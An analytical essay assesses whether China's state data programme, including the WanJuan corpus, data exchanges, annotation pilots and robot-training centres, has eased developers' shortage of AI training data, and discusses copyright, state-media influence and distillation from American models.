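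The laboratory released the first WanJuan (万卷, "ten thousand scrolls") corpus that August. It contained over two terabytes, about half of it Chinese and English text from sources such as web pages, patents and textbooks. The rest was mostly video, largely from China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group, plus documents that combine text and images. The main licence, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, allows commercial use if the user credits the source, though some components have their own terms.

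The text is roughly 250 billion tokens, under 1% of a 30-trillion-token pre-training corpus. The main later releases added no Chinese text. WanJuan-CC made 100 billion tokens of filtered English web text public in 2024, and the 2025 "Silk Road" edition began with Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese.

Shanghai also backs a company, Kupasi (库帕思), that processes and sells corpora. In April 2026 the city announced plans for a "strategic corpus base" and said it would explore an open-source community for high-quality datasets, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026). However, a company that sells corpora has less reason to share its best ones with such a community.

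The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, now at version 4.0, focuses on Chinese web text and saves developers the work of filtering Chinese web pages. The Cyber Security Association of China, which the CAC supervises, released the first version in December 2023, with about 50 billion tokens. WanJuan, by contrast, draws on the archives of alliance members and includes video.

Both raise the concern that official selection will spread official narratives. The best evidence on the mechanism is a 2026 study in *Nature*, which examined state media in training data generally and did not test the NDA's datasets. It found Chinese state-media material in open training data, and further training on such material made a model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. Ordinary web crawls already pick up state media because it is free to read and widely reprinted. But a corpus with broadcasters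 and Party newspapers among its suppliers could raise the proportion, particularly if a developer repeats the corpus during training because its text is clean.

The same text helps models learn Chinese. Edited news and textbooks have few spelling mistakes and cover places, laws and events that English sources neglect, though they are weaker on slang, dialect and ordinary argument. The political risk is small for a model that answers questions about chemistry or grammar. A developer whose model explains recent Chinese history would need to balance the corpus with other sources, which are harder to use openly in China because of the ban on content that violates official values.

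### Copyright

The compiler of a corpus can license only the rights it has, so an open licence on the corpus does not by itself give developers the right to copy every page in it. Registering the dataset doesn't grant that right either. A company may have lawfully obtained a million articles and still need their publishers' permission to copy them for training.

The National Data Administration's draft plan proposed wider fair use, which would have offered a way around this, but the final plan left this out. The NDA could not have changed the law by itself in any case. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, such as private study and news reporting, and allows others only where a law or a State Council regulation provides for them. None of the listed exceptions is for commercial AI training. The rules on generative AI that the CAC and other bodies issued in 2023 also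 require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data.

The final plan leans towards licensing instead, but it does not specify whether developers would negotiate with each publisher or pay a collective body. A company like Tencent can afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers, but a university laboratory probably cannot.

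## Has the programme eased developers' shortage of data?

Three things would be better evidence than the national totals that developers are less short of data: a developer naming a state-pooled dataset among its sources, a team reporting how the same model performs when trained with and without such a dataset, or buyers paying for a dataset and later buying more.

Cumulative data sales linked to AI training had reached nearly 4 billion yuan by mid-2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). That is about 2% of one year's turnover in the whole Chinese data market, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission estimates at over 200 billion yuan. The sales total does not separate repeat customers from firms that bought once and were disappointed.

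### General text

The leading developers disclose little about their training text. Their technical reports give pre-training corpora of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 (2025), 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 (2025) and 36 trillion for Qwen3 (2025). They mostly describe the contents by type, such as web pages, books, code and mathematics. None of the four reports names a state-pooled corpus. The GLM-4.5 report credits FineWeb-2, a free corpus from the American company Hugging Face, for some of the model's multilingual text.

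This omission is weak evidence. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) notes that most prominent Chinese models rely on proprietary data. A company that lists its sources helps its competitors and any publisher thinking of suing. A corpus that supplied 1% of the text might not be mentioned in any case. All four reports also came out before the NDA's main plan of June 2026, so they cannot show its effects.

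Text pooled with state support is easier to find in smaller projects. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its InternLM model on WanJuan, a corpus it had compiled itself. WanJuan also supplies 10.1% of the documents in the second version of Fineweb-edu-chinese, an open dataset of 420 billion tokens that Yu and colleagues made by filtering existing Chinese collections. Another 38% comes from three collections by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed institute, so publicly funded work supplied nearly half of the dataset's documents. However, WanJuan came out two months before the NDA opened, so the agency can take little credit for it.

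Yu and colleagues also ran a controlled test using the first version of their dataset, which contains no WanJuan text. They used a language model to grade a sample of documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the grades. They discarded everything that scored below 3 and removed near-duplicates. They then trained two identical language models from scratch, each with about two billion parameters, one on the filtered text and the other on a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered pool. Each model processed over 50 billion tokens.

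The team tested both models on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of Chinese multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%. After roughly 45,000 training steps, the model trained on filtered text improved sharply and moved well ahead of the other, though both stayed below 40%. The models and the amount of text were the same, so the difference in text is the likely cause. But a late jump in a single run is weaker evidence than a steady lead across several runs. The filter also favours pages that resemble textbooks, and the tests resemble school exams, so the result may overstate the benefit for other uses, such as writing stories.

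The team also tried synthetic text, using a Chinese model to write textbook chapters, stories and how-to guides from encyclopaedia entries, forum answers and technical blogs. After removing duplicates, they had 15 million passages. A model trained on these did only slightly better than the one trained on the random sample. Yu and colleagues blame the text's repetitive style and heavy formatting.

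Filtering helps developers make better use of their text but leaves them with less of it. Only 17.5% of the documents in the pool for the second version scored above 3, and the 420 billion tokens that were kept equal little more than 1% of the size of Qwen3's corpus.

The NDA's main claim about Chinese text is that it makes up more than 60% of the training data for most domestic models, and as much as 80% for some. Liu Liehong gave these figures at a press conference in August 2025. GMT8 Press' *The proportion of Chinese data used for training AI models* (2025) reported them along with an official claim that the growing supply of Chinese data was rapidly improving performance.

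The percentages do not establish that claim. Chinese text could come from a state corpus, a company's own app, a web crawl or machine translation, and a developer can raise the Chinese share by using less English. The result also depends on which models the NDA counted. A small model that a hospital has trained on Chinese case notes might count as much as DeepSeek's largest. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the training corpus for its V2 model had about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones, so Chinese made up no more than 53%.

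If Chinese did make up 60% of the training data for large general models, a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would contain 18 trillion Chinese tokens, over 40 times as many as the filtered dataset from Yu and colleagues. Chinese text would then look fairly plentiful, at least for the biggest companies, and the official figures would be evidence against a severe shortage.

Smaller developers have seen less change. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reported in August that WeChat and Douyin remained closed and that publishers were adding bans on AI training. In March 2026 Beijing's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) included textbooks, digitised holdings of the National Library and old web pages in a list of wanted datasets. The bureau's third list of the year included a request for text in eight foreign languages, five of which were the languages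 with which WanJuan's free "Silk Road" edition began in 2025. The requester either did not know about that corpus or needed more than it contains.

### Expert data and distillation

A developer without enough expert-made data can get a substitute from a stronger model. In distillation, this "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the developer keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

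One paper in the review, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024, shows how little material this can take. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Paying specialists to write thousands of worked solutions would have cost far more.

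In Pierson and Wang's *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that Chinese laboratories rely so heavily on distillation partly because they struggle to find enough useful data, which government departments and companies keep in separate silos. The NDA is trying to solve this problem. If Lu is right, opening the silos should reduce the need for American models.

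The argument works well for knowledge that institutions already have on file, such as a hospital's case notes with the doctors' reasoning, but less well for the o1 example. No ministry has an archive of worked answers to hard problems in the form a model needs, so somebody has to write them. Silos also do little to explain another case in the review, in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer gave Reuters a different motive: computing power is scarce, and one expensive query to an American model yields an answer that a team can reuse many times. Laboratories would probably go on distilling even if the NDA opened every silo, so the spread of distillation does not by itself show that the programme has failed.

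The American and Chinese governments also disagree about distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)).

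In September the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, American models have been a more important source of post-training data than anything the NDA has organised. Only the developers can test this, by comparing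 models trained with and without the distilled examples.

Developers can also train models on the output of Chinese models. Yu and colleagues generated conversations with DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B and kept about 70,000 of them. A small model fine-tuned on these scored higher overall on a Chinese test of helpfulness, writing and reasoning than the same model fine-tuned on either of two larger datasets. Using Chinese models reduces dependence on American companies, but the training data still consists of machine-generated answers rather than new expert work. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation leaves developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

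The NDA's alternative is to pay more experts to annotate data, and there is little sign yet of what developers have gained from it. 高 named none of the 260 models that the pilot cities' labelled data had served. Developers are still looking for this kind of data. Beijing's March list includes a request for conversations that contain a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The third list includes a request for difficult university science questions. At least 95% of the content must be accurate, and the buyer's chosen model must get no more than 45% of the questions right. As the model improves, some questions no longer qualify and experts have to write harder ones, so a one-off campaign cannot end this kind of shortage.

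### Industry records

When a company improves its model with its own records, that shows the records are useful, but not that anyone else can now get them.

The official results mostly do not fill that gap. At the August 2025 press conference, 环球网 reported, Liu gave three examples of companies benefiting from data. One used data to guide its use of fertiliser and raised output by 5.5%. Another trained an industry model on well logs (measurements taken down a borehole) and made its drilling decisions 15 times more efficient. A third matched truck drivers with cargo within minutes and ran each truck over 30% more efficiently.

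Liu did not name the companies or say who had measured the gains. Only the drilling example clearly involves training a model. Weather alone can change a harvest by 5.5% between years, so judging that result would require a comparison with similar fields in the same season. A 15-fold gain in the efficiency of decisions may mean that engineers decide faster, which is useful but doesn't mean that they drill in better places.

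The gains at Nanjing Steel and China Unicom are better documented, with figures for a model's accuracy before and after. But Nanjing Steel used its own records to improve its own process, and China Unicom itself built the collection behind its result. Similarly, one of the NDA's exemplary cases is the "China Mobile High-quality Dataset for R&D Large Models", which a China Mobile subsidiary made, according to the Jiangsu government. Better evidence would come from an outside developer that licensed a factory's records, trained a model on them and had an independent tester try it at a different factory.

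Beijing's lists suggest that access is still difficult. In March a developer asked for chest CT scans with the radiologists' reports, and the third list includes a similar request. Chinese hospitals produce such scans every day. The bureau may have found a supplier for the first developer and then heard from another, but the need remained.

The lists also show that buyers and officials describe data differently. Buyers mostly specify accuracy, format and variety, and seldom mention volume. One buyer, seeking data for a model that helps ship inspectors, asked for at least 10,000 instruction examples, an expert approval rate of at least 80%, and correct citations of the rules in at least 95% of cases.

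### Robot data

Both lists open with world models and embodied AI, which account for 12 of the 80 requests (15%) in March and 16 of the 65 (25%) in the third list. Different companies may have answered each call, so the rise is not firm evidence of growing demand, but developers clearly don't have enough of this data.

The data is expensive because of what buyers require. For one dataset on robot hands, the buyer wanted video, joint positions and touch readings at 30 or more samples a second, with all the sensors synchronised to within 16 milliseconds. Another buyer wanted recordings of garment workers that combine two camera angles with movement and muscle signals from their hands, plus labels for defects and each worker's skill level.

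The state can add directly to the supply of data for training robots by paying people to produce it, without having to persuade existing holders to share. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that state-funded centres where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere. Start-ups also record and simulate movements themselves, and the online retailer JD has launched an exchange for embodied-AI data.

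The centres are the most plausible case of the state creating data that did not exist before, but two difficulties limit what they can contribute. The first is that their recordings may not be realistic enough. A buyer on Beijing's third list asked for recordings from real homes, shops and factories and ruled out scripted, laboratory-like or overacted samples, which a training centre with a mock kitchen may produce. The second is that robots differ. One request is for data from a single model of robot arm, the UR7e, and a robot with longer arms or a different gripper cannot simply copy its movements. A better measure of the centres' success than hours recorded would therefore be how often robots from several manufacturers complete an unfamiliar task before and after training on the recordings.

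### A durable advantage?

Some observers expect data to become one of China's main strengths in AI. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, reports that analysts see language data as a "more winnable" contest for China than chips, which are subject to American restrictions, though they also mention continuing problems with scarcity and quality. An advantage in open text would be hard to keep, because American developers can download WanJuan as easily as Chinese ones can.

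The commission's case for factory and robot data is stronger, since China has a huge manufacturing base and many working robots. Foreign competitors cannot scrape this data because companies keep it secret, which would make China's advantage last. But most Chinese developers can't get it either, so it helps only the company that owns it unless contracts and shared systems give selected developers access.

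The commission itself doubts that the official market has eased the shortage. It partly blames a vicious circle in which low trading makes companies lose confidence that the exchanges have anything valuable or unique, so they stay away and trading stays low. Private deals may be doing better, but outsiders see little of them.

Regulation is another obstacle. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, described Chinese training data as insufficient, low in quality and scattered, and blamed the business environment, regulation and poor use of public data. Lin proposed an exemption from intellectual property rules, and regulation that is lenient about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out. Policy has since favoured neither proposal, as the NDA dropped its plan for wider fair use and TC609's quality rules restrict the content of training data.

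The NDA has at least begun to pay more attention to demand. At a meeting on 27 October 2026, reported in 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会* (2026), it called for supply to follow need. Officials are to survey organisations connected with the annotation pilot cities, map the datasets those organisations want in the short and longer term, and judge the work by its effect in real applications. At the Xiamen meeting in November, the NDA listed four stages of building a dataset, starting with defining the need, followed by data management, annotation and testing (邱).

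This is a sensible order, but it comes late for a programme that had already counted 126,000 datasets by August. The most useful decision in October may be a more technical one, the NDA's plan to put annotated datasets on the national register and track how people use those that pass a quality test. If it publishes the results, including the names of the users and the change in their models' performance, outsiders will be able to see which datasets developers train on.
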